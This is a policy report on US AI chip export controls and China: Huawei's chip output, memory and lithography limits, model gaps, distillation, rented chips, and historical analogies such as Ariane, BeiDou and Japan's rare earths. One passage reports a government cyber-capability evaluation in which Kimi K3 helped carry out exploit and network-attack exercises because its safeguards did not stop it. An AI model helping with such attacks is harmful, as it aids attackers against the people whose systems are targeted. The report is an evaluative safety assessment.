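Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Epoch converts both totals into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 because the chips differ so much in speed. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C doesn't directly support 8-bit arithmetic, so it counts as about 0.77 of an H100 based on its 16-bit speed.

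| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
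| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The last column multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by these ratios, and its sum is within about 1% of Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips add up to 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, had together supplied about 30% as much computing power as Huawei when ChinaTalk counted in April. If that ratio still holds, China makes about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

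Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their rated speed suggests. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. One reason is that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

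### Memory and machines

About two-fifths of the computing power in the table relies on foreign memory, and that supply is running out. In the last months of 2024, before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for well over a million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest this year. Huawei's output has risen since the controls partly because of this stockpile, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems of what China can make alone.

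Analysts expect CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to start 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But only a fifth of its output of HBM3, a recent generation of this memory, is usable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

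That forecast probably understates what China can do without foreign memory, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that use the slower kind. The table's two rows with Chinese memory already add up to half a million H100-equivalents, about 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026. The 950PR is a poor chip for some work, but it suits the stage where a model reads a user's request, which needs a lot of calculation and relatively little memory traffic.

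The other limit is lithography. SMIC, the foundry on which Huawei increasingly relies, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but the chance that a piece has no defects falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone chips have no defects. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre pieces would have none. Huawei probably shrank the pieces in the 950 for this reason, and the new chip has a lower rated speed than the 910C.

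Epoch AI does not expect Chinese lithography machines that can replace ASML's best until after 2030, but investors are less sure. ASML's shares plunged on reports that a state-backed Chinese company would mass-produce lithography machines, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. If the machines are an older type, they would let SMIC make more chips, but not chips with much smaller features.

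Export controls have steered Chinese investment towards chips with stacked layers of circuitry, because most of the machines that bond the layers are not restricted. Huawei plans to use stacking in its AI chips from 2030, two years after Nvidia. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

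In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, though more than half of what Nvidia makes now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030. They attribute much of the gap to the export controls, which limit both the number and speed of Huawei's chips.

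### How far behind the models are

Chinese models are months behind American ones, a smaller gap than in chips, where China is years behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cyber skills, it matched an American model only four months older. The British AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

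The British institute and CAISI jointly tested the next leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. One of the two exercises in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76%. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

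In the second exercise, each model attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

The testers called the results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and no one defended the simulated network. The exercises covered only hacking, where the gap may be larger than elsewhere. Still, Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping, and an attacker can try again after a failure. At a one-in-ten success rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

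Chinese models lag American ones by about half as much as the difference in computing power would suggest. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but Chinese models are about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, and China also doubles its compute each year, it would need ln 16 / ln 8 years, or 16 months, to reach the present American level. A more detailed estimate by the Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls, is 13 months.

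### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may explain much of the difference. It gives a developer the results of someone else's expensive training for the price of the queries. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress estimates distillation of American models recovers about half of the 13 months. If the institute attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual lag to distillation, its figure also includes the effects of good engineering, published research and any compute it missed.

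Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. OpenAI has made similar accusations about people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture. The effects of American companies' new safeguards against distillation are better evidence. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed both companies and that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

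This complicates the argument that a six-month gap proves the chip controls useless, because the gap might have been about a year if American companies had protected their models better. But it also weakens the case for relying on chip controls, since a rival that can learn from the leader's products doesn't need to match its compute. The rival still depends on the leader staying ahead, because it can learn this way only what another model can already do.

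### Moonshot without rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute good enough to train the most advanced models. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of being developed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply roughly another fifth of China's compute.

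Kimi K3 was built partly with Blackwell chips. Moonshot had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither had enough of the chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. The model that Britain and America tested therefore shows what China can do when restricted chips still reach it, but is little evidence of what it could do with Chinese chips alone.

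The remote-access rule may soon provide a better test. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all the chips it rents abroad. Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. The person expects the next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but it may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent's president has told analysts that the company's model training will slow down too.

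These are forecasts, mostly from unnamed people, and Moonshot may find other suppliers. It has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, though the American rule applies there too. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add six months to the American lead, nearly doubling it, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. A week after the rule came out, Nvidia's board gave Jensen Huang his job back under pressure from President Trump.

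The restrictions will affect Chinese companies differently. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips and can pay for research with income from other businesses. Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need frequent releases to attract investors. A long chip shortage could therefore slow China's AI developers and also reduce their number, leaving mostly very large companies.

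### A home market without Nvidia

Chinese AI chips have advanced furthest as a substitute in China's own market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to supply about 90% of the Chinese market in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

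Much of this is Beijing's choice as well as Washington's. To make companies buy Chinese chips, Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the roughly 880,000 H200s and similar chips that Washington approved, which have about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in the whole year. It has also discouraged companies from using Nvidia's weaker H20, even though customers wait up to six months for large Chinese AI servers.

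Guaranteed customers help a young industry grow. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026) notes that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. A manufacturer can borrow against orders of that size to expand. Customers also help improve software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because the most demanding AI developers kept finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers who must work with Ascend chips could help improve CANN in the same way.

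A 90% share of the home market still leaves China dependent on foreign chips, because that share covers only new chips sold in China. Chinese developers also use older imports, smuggled chips and rented ones. Counting all of these, the Institute for Progress expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That forecast came before the remote-access rule, which may lower the American share by reducing China's total compute.

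Huawei is barely a supplier to buyers outside China. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in September that Huawei has no plan for a full international expansion because it cannot meet demand at home. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei sends limited volumes to a few countries. This goes against the warning that refusing to sell chips to China would soon hand foreign markets to Huawei. The controls have so far limited Huawei's exports by adding to the chip shortage in China.

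That could change. If Huawei made the equivalent of 12 million H100s a year in 2030, even a quarter of its output would be three million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China had in April 2026. Huawei might by then produce nearly a tenth of world output. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a second supplier with a tenth of world output gives buyers substantial protection. Foreign buyers, however, would benefit only from the part of Huawei's output that China is willing to export.

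### Models that other countries can already use

China is already a second supplier of AI models. Four of the five best-performing open-weight models are Chinese, and European companies including Siemens have experimented with them, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. They call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out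 of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

The chairs' warning about removal resembles the argument that American exporters make about CUDA, with the countries reversed. Models are usually easier to replace than chips, but a company that has retrained a Chinese model on its own data and tested it for months would find switching harder.

Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to release open models. A company short of chips cannot serve customers worldwide from its own data centres, but if it releases its model openly, customers can run it on their own chips. Moonshot had so few chips that it stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch. But releasing models openly also helps little-known companies win users, and some American and French developers do it without any chip shortage, so the controls are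 at most one cause.

Chinese open models give other countries a real alternative to American ones, but their developers still rely a good deal on American chips and models. If the United States cut off access to both, foreign users might wait longer for better versions. Holding China back would therefore leave middle powers more dependent on American developers, at least until Chinese chips improved. Funding is another weakness, because companies that give their models away still need money to build the next ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

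### What would have happened without the controls

China was funding its own chip industry years before the October 2022 controls, and its national AI plan dates from 2017. The controls may, however, have changed how Chinese companies behaved, since they had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips for the sake of national policy. By ChinaTalk's count, they still bought about 1.5 million H20s under the controls before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025.

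Critics of the controls can therefore argue that Washington helped Huawei in a way Beijing could not have managed alone. The blocked H200s are evidence against this, because Beijing kept out a better chip when Washington was ready to allow its sale. Yet Beijing might not have been willing to go without better chips in 2021, when Huawei had less to offer and Chinese companies had not yet had their supply cut off. Most plausibly, the controls brought forward a shift to Chinese chips that Beijing would eventually have tried to force, though nobody can say by how many years.

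Building a substitute also uses resources that could have gone into better models now. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) observes that scarce compute makes Chinese companies choose between near-term progress on models and protection against later sanctions. Engineers who are adapting a model to Ascend chips, for example, aren't improving it. Because work on the substitute causes part of the delay, evidence that the controls slow China down is not evidence against their creating a second supplier, and vice versa.

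Economists have measured the controls' costs to American sellers better than their effects on Chinese innovation. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani and three colleagues, compares American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with companies whose customers did not. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. There was no sign that they replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

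These findings support the critics on cost. They also suggest how controls can help Chinese suppliers, since Chinese customers dropped by American companies need someone else to buy from. But the study covers many industries, not AI chips in particular, and Nvidia has had no trouble replacing the Chinese customers it lost because demand for its chips exceeds supply. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, so it cannot show whether the Chinese customers went on to innovate more or simply paid more for worse goods.

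The chip controls have never had a clean test, because the rules kept changing and China kept getting chips outside them. Washington has repeatedly changed what Nvidia may sell to China, and the H200, which it licensed in 2026, is about six times as fast as the H20 it allowed earlier. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each tightening and smuggled or rented them afterwards. The record from 2022 to 2026 therefore shows the effects of changing controls that companies could get around. Strict controls would probably have delayed China more and created a stronger push for Chinese chips.

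Money is the other main reason to be cautious. Chan, a Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, wrote in testimony to a House committee that Chinese laboratories lack compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. Goldman Sachs projects that five large American companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts, Heffernan reports. A sevenfold difference in spending would leave China well behind even without controls. But the controls may cause some of that difference, because a company that cannot buy good chips has less to spend its money on.

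### The years that each side's case depends on

The evidence suggests that restrictions will hold China back for the next two or three years. Huawei is running out of foreign memory chips, Chinese ones are not ready to replace them, and the developers most dependent on rented chips expect long delays. If the decisive period for AI ends before 2030, as Amodei expects, a Chinese chip industry that matures later will matter little to the outcome.

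The critics' case becomes stronger over the following decade. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will limit Huawei less and chip speed will limit it more. Stacking may improve speed after 2030, which would leave less for later controls to withhold. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Chan's view that the gap with American models will widen in the near term, but that China will later become less vulnerable to a cut-off. Epoch AI estimates that a disruption to semiconductor supplies would currently hurt China 2.7 times as much as the United States.

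An early sign of how quickly that will change could come in 2027. Huawei already has a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, but it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, larger than any known Chinese run, in about five weeks if its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, which is still uncertain. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can keep long training runs going at close to Western performance.

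## What refused allies and partners did in earlier cases

China can spend heavily to replace American chips, and it can make its companies buy the replacements. Most other countries that worry about losing access to those chips are smaller, and many are American allies. Several times since the 1960s, countries on reasonable terms with a dominant supplier have lost access to its technology or feared they would. Some built a lasting alternative, some only reduced their dependence, and France spent a lot on developing its own computers but still needed American ones.

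### Computers for the French bomb

In April 1964 the Johnson administration decided not to help France build an independent nuclear force. Its *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) opposed any new nuclear force outside NATO's control. It ruled out sales of equipment that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads and missiles, or would identify the United States as a major supplier. The French Atomic Energy Commission wanted the largest computers made by IBM and Control Data Corporation, which could do the calculations for a hydrogen bomb.

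Accounts differ on when Washington refused. *Will US Export Restrictions Work?*, an essay from the Indian research institute NCAER, gives 1964, while other histories give 1966. The later date is more likely because Secretary of State Dean Rusk was still undecided about two computer sales when he wrote to the White House at the end of 1964 (*Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*).

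In the same letter, Rusk supported selling France 63 kilograms of uranium-235. The United States had agreed in 1959 to supply it, and he thought the French would see a refusal as breaking a firm commitment. No agreement covered the computers. The uranium agreement gave France a protection that allied users of Anthropic's models lacked when they lost access in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that those users had no contractual remedy.

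In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry. The refusal was one motive. Another was General Electric's takeover in 1964 of Bull, France's leading computer maker. NCAER says the government planned to invest more than a billion francs, then about $200 million. IBM was spending about $5 billion at the time on a single family of computers, the System/360.

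Much of the French money went to a new company, CII, which began by selling an American design under licence. *Plan Calcul* (2022), an archival study of the programme, finds that the government wanted to avoid running the industry like a state arsenal but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European venture in 1973. Two years later a new French government pulled out and merged CII with the French arm of Honeywell, an American company. The programme left behind a respected research institute, now called Inria, but no lasting rival to IBM.

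France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 anyway. Its weapons designers still wanted American computers years later, and in 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the French that the United States would consider sympathetically a request for Control Data's 7600. The French ordered one, but licensing officials balked because their instructions still banned such sales, according to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. IBM complained because the government had consistently told it that this business was forbidden.

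Kissinger recommended the sale in May 1976, in his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal might slow the French programme somewhat but could not stop it, and that a sale might win French help in tightening the rules on nuclear exports. Without the new machine, he wrote, the French might try to combine several less advanced American computers they already had. Ten years after the Plan Calcul began, France had nuclear weapons but still depended on American computers to improve them.

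Washington treated jet engines differently. In June 1973 President Nixon let General Electric develop an airliner engine with the French company SNECMA, using technology from the B-1 bomber. According to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, France had to protect the technology and agree not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. The engine, the CFM56, became one of the best-selling airline engines ever made. France gained a large export industry that depended on its American partner.

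### A satellite that could not earn money

In the 1960s the United States launched European scientific satellites free or at low cost, but it was much warier of satellites that might compete with American ones. Intelsat, the international body that ran the first commercial communications satellites, allotted votes by investment. Comsat, an American company, started with 61% of the votes, enough for a veto. A 1965 presidential directive barred American agencies from giving foreign countries help that would significantly encourage communications satellites of their own.

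In 1968 France and West Germany asked NASA to launch Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites. NASA agreed, for a fee, if the project was experimental. Symphonie's directors took this to mean that NASA would not launch a commercial successor. In October 1970 the State Department offered to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members objected, which Europeans understood to mean that two-thirds would have to vote against it. Four months later, under pressure from Comsat and the aerospace industry, the department said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, from a collection of NASA documents, includes a later letter in which the Americans acknowledged that access to launchers was the Europeans' greatest concern.

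Europe's own rocket, Europa, was failing. The last of its 11 test launches between 1964 and 1971 ended in failure, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* (2014). France and West Germany had to accept American terms for launching their two Symphonie satellites. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975 on condition that their owners used them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes (Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*).

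ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* credits this restriction with the birth of Ariane, the rocket the company builds. But ten countries approved Ariane on 31 July 1973, almost a year before France and West Germany signed the final Symphonie agreement, so only the earlier American positions can have influenced them. France had also wanted a European rocket for years. It won over its partners by taking on the financial risk, asking them to pay only 40% of the cost, and backing other projects they cared about more.

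Britain had long argued that Europe should buy cheaper American launches. Washington offered Europe a share in developing the Space Shuttle for about $1 billion, roughly what Europeans then expected to spend on their own launcher. But European governments had adopted a rule favouring European rockets that cost no more than 125% of the price of a foreign one. That limit did not apply if the United States refused a launch, so a refusal would have made it easier to justify paying for a European rocket.

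Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979. Via Satellite (2026) recounts that Aérospatiale, one of its main builders, still thought the launch business too risky to lead, and the French space agency became the largest shareholder in the company that sold the launches. Ariane also benefited by chance when President Reagan largely withdrew the Space Shuttle from commercial work after the Challenger disaster in 1986, and it went on to win more than half of the commercial market.

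Europe had independent access to space for 44 years, then lost it for about a year. The last Ariane 5 flew in 2023, when Ariane 6 was almost four years late and the war in Ukraine had ended European launches of Russian Soyuz rockets. The European Commission agreed to pay the American company SpaceX €180 million to launch navigation satellites (Schaefer, 2026, *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*). Ariane 6 has flown since July 2024, but European companies made seven launches in 2025, compared with 193 from the United States. An Ariane launch can cost up to three times as much as a SpaceX launch. European governments have added €210 million a year in subsidies to keep Ariane 6 flying (European Spaceflight, *Falcon 9 Galileo Launch Highlights Ariane 6 Failure*).

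### Alternatives to GPS

Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems because they might lose the Global Positioning System (GPS) signal in a crisis, even though the United States has never refused them GPS. The civilian signal is free to anyone with a receiver, but the American military runs the system and deliberately made that signal less accurate until May 2000.

American use of GPS in the 1991 Gulf War alarmed Chinese officials. Two years later China accused the United States of jamming the navigation system of the Yinhe, a container ship that American officials suspected of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran. China began work on BeiDou, its own satellite navigation system, in 1994, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* (2024).

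A retired Chinese officer later traced BeiDou to an incident in 1996, when the army lost track of two missiles it had fired near Taiwan. He told the journalist Minnie Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, that Chinese officials blamed GPS interference. The incident cannot be why China started the programme, because work had begun two years earlier, but it may have brought BeiDou more money. Losing track of the missiles also doesn't prove that the Americans interfered. China launched its first BeiDou satellite in 2000, covered the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and reached the whole world in 2020, 26 years after work began.

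The European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 despite American objections. Private investors were supposed to share the cost, but negotiations collapsed in 2007 and the public paid the more than €10 billion instead. China had joined the project in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the sensitive parts, which gave China another reason to concentrate on its own system, BeiDou. Galileo began service in 2016. Its most precise service is now accurate to 20 centimetres horizontally, according to ESA's *Galileo's first Ariane 6 launch strengthens European resilience*.

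Europe built Galileo to avoid relying on the American GPS, but during a gap in its own launch capacity it had to launch four of the system's satellites on SpaceX rockets. The EU first had to negotiate a security agreement with Washington to protect sensitive technology on the satellites while workers prepared them in the United States, SpaceNews reported.

Ordinary users now depend on GPS very little. Most new phones can combine signals from several systems, and a 2017 agreement between the US and China made some civilian GPS and BeiDou signals compatible. If one system fails, the phone uses the others, and its owner may not notice. AI developers would find it much harder to move their software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's because the two companies share no such standard.

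BeiDou has given China some of the power that it feared the United States held through GPS. The Taipei Times' *China celebrates completion of rival satellite system* (2020) suggests that countries using BeiDou may have to support Beijing on issues such as Taiwan or risk losing access. The threat is weak against civilians, who can use GPS or Galileo, but more serious for armed forces that rely on BeiDou's restricted military signal. In 2018, Pakistan became the first foreign country to receive full access to that signal.

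### Japan's search for rare earths

In the next case, the supplier was China, which in 2010 produced about 97% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and electronics. China had already cut its export quota for the year by about 40% when a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands on 7 September. Japan detained the captain, and later that month traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan.

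Beijing denied that it had imposed an embargo, and economists who have since studied the customs data disagree about how much of the fall in trade was due to the quotas. Shipments had resumed by late November. Japanese manufacturers had seen how exposed they were, whether or not Beijing had ordered a ban.

Japan's government set aside ¥100 billion, then about $1.2 billion, for new mines, recycling, stockpiles and research into substitutes. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for long-term supplies. Honda later developed a hybrid car motor whose magnets contain no heavy rare earths, the scarcest kind. Japan also joined the United States and the EU in challenging China's quotas at the World Trade Organization. They won in 2014, and China abolished the quotas the next year.

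Rare earth prices soared in 2011 and then collapsed. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders gave it longer to repay and reduced its interest. Japan had to support Lynas, its new supplier, for years after the danger seemed to have passed, while Chinese material was cheap.

China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing Chinese supplies would then multiply costs by 1.6 instead of 3.2. Japan was therefore better protected than most countries when China tightened its controls again in 2025, but it was still exposed in heavy rare earths, because China refined almost all of the world's supply and nobody else could make up a shortfall.

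### Knowledge that crossed borders

Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery to itself was one of the least successful refusals. From the 18th century it banned exports of the machinery and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had managed an English cotton mill, left in 1789 having memorized the designs, and by the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell of Boston studied power looms on a visit to Britain and had his own version working by 1814. Parliament let skilled workers leave in 1824 and ended the ban on machinery exports in 1843, by which time foreign manufacturers had long been making their own.

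American controls on encryption software failed faster because programmers abroad could write equivalent software from published mathematics. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

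Satellites are harder to copy than software, but foreign makers can replace the American parts. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules, which cover even small components. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space then offered a satellite supposedly free of parts subject to those rules, and China bought several. Lind and Mastanduno blame the rules for American makers' loss of market share, but demand for satellites also fell sharply after 2001. In 2013 investigators found that an American supplier had wrongly classified some of the Thales Alenia satellite's electronics as exempt from the rules, and the company gave up the product. By then Congress had allowed looser rules for most commercial satellites.

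### Sharing reactors under inspection

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a government moving from refusal to wide access. Under a 1946 law, the United States stopped sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, its wartime partner. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and then a hydrogen bomb before Washington resumed full cooperation in 1958. Refusal gave the United States little influence over foreign programmes. According to *Government Support*, a history on the Atomic Insights blog, officials who wanted to keep the embargo lost to those who warned that Washington would have no control over reactors that other countries designed and built themselves.

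Under Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 programme, the United States supplied research reactors, training and fuel to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections. Some buyers eventually became competitors. France built its first large series of nuclear power stations under licence from the American company Westinghouse, then developed its own version. South Korea also learned from American designs, and in 2009 it won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

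A supplier can alarm its buyers as much by running short as by refusing to sell to them. Into the 1970s, most non-communist countries with modern reactors relied on the United States to enrich their uranium. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new orders because its plants were fully booked, which helped two young European enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, find customers.

India misused its Canadian reactor, but researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help generally leads to weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argues that civilian programmes rarely lead to bombs, partly because inspections and the threat of losing foreign supplies discourage governments from trying to build them.

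*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, notes that critics often object to AI proposals based on nuclear policy because the two fields differ so much. For example, inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear fuel, but they can't tell by looking at a chip which model it is training. The nuclear case is more useful as evidence about buyers, several of whom learned enough from broad access to the technology to compete with the country that supplied them.

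### The refusals that nobody remembers

These cases make refusal look more likely to create a rival than it probably is. Historians have more reason to write about Ariane than about a country that accepted a refusal and did without. Suppose ten of 100 refusals led to a rival, and historians covered nine of those ten and nine of the other 90. Half of the refusals they covered would then have led to a rival, compared with a tenth of all refusals.

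In the late 1990s Congress banned exports of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter. Japan, which had badly wanted the F-22, ordered another American fighter, the F-35, in 2011. It agreed to develop a fighter with Britain and Italy only in 2022, and that aircraft is not due until the mid-2030s.

Even in the successful cases, refusal may have mattered less than it appears. Europeans were building rockets four years before NASA answered the request to launch Symphonie, and China had the idea for its own navigation system in the 1980s. The refusals mainly helped people who already wanted an independent supply get funding for it.

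### What made an alternative work

| Technology and buyer | Public money | Time to a working alternative | Dependence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers, France | More than 1 billion francs planned | None for the largest machines | Continued |
| Satellite launches, Europe | About $1 billion expected in 1970 | 6 years from approval | Ended for 44 years, then returned for about a year |
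| Satellite navigation, EU | More than €10 billion | 14 years from approval | Almost ended |
| Satellite navigation, China | Billions of yuan by 2009 | 26 years to worldwide service | Ended |
| Rare earths, Japan | ¥100 billion at first | About 2 years to first supplies from Lynas | Fell by about a third |

Copying was easiest when one person could carry the knowledge, as with spinning machines, or anyone could look it up, as with encryption. Neither needed much public money. Rockets and navigation satellites needed a great deal, but their builders had a fixed target. A rocket that puts a satellite into the right orbit is useful even if a better one exists. Under the Plan Calcul, French computer makers had to match IBM, which kept releasing faster machines and whose customers had already written their programs for IBM computers.

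AI chips are more like the computers than the rockets, especially for developers who train leading models and compete on speed. A hospital or ministry that only runs a finished model has requirements that change less, so an older or slower chip may be good enough.

Guaranteed buyers helped Ariane through its early years and kept Lynas in business when prices fell. CII also had the French state as a customer, but it could not keep up with IBM. Guaranteed orders can keep a company in business whether or not it improves. Ariane also had to win foreign customers, and it declined when SpaceX offered them much lower prices.

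The hardest part of replacing a supplier was the time it took. Japan's new supplier arrived the fastest of the five, but still took far longer than the two-month interruption that had prompted the change. The Ariane rocket came too late to launch the Symphonie satellites. A government that starts building an alternative only after a refusal will usually have to get through the first crisis with stockpiles, older equipment or whatever terms the original supplier offers.

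## How governments have bargained with chips, chip tools and minerals since 2018

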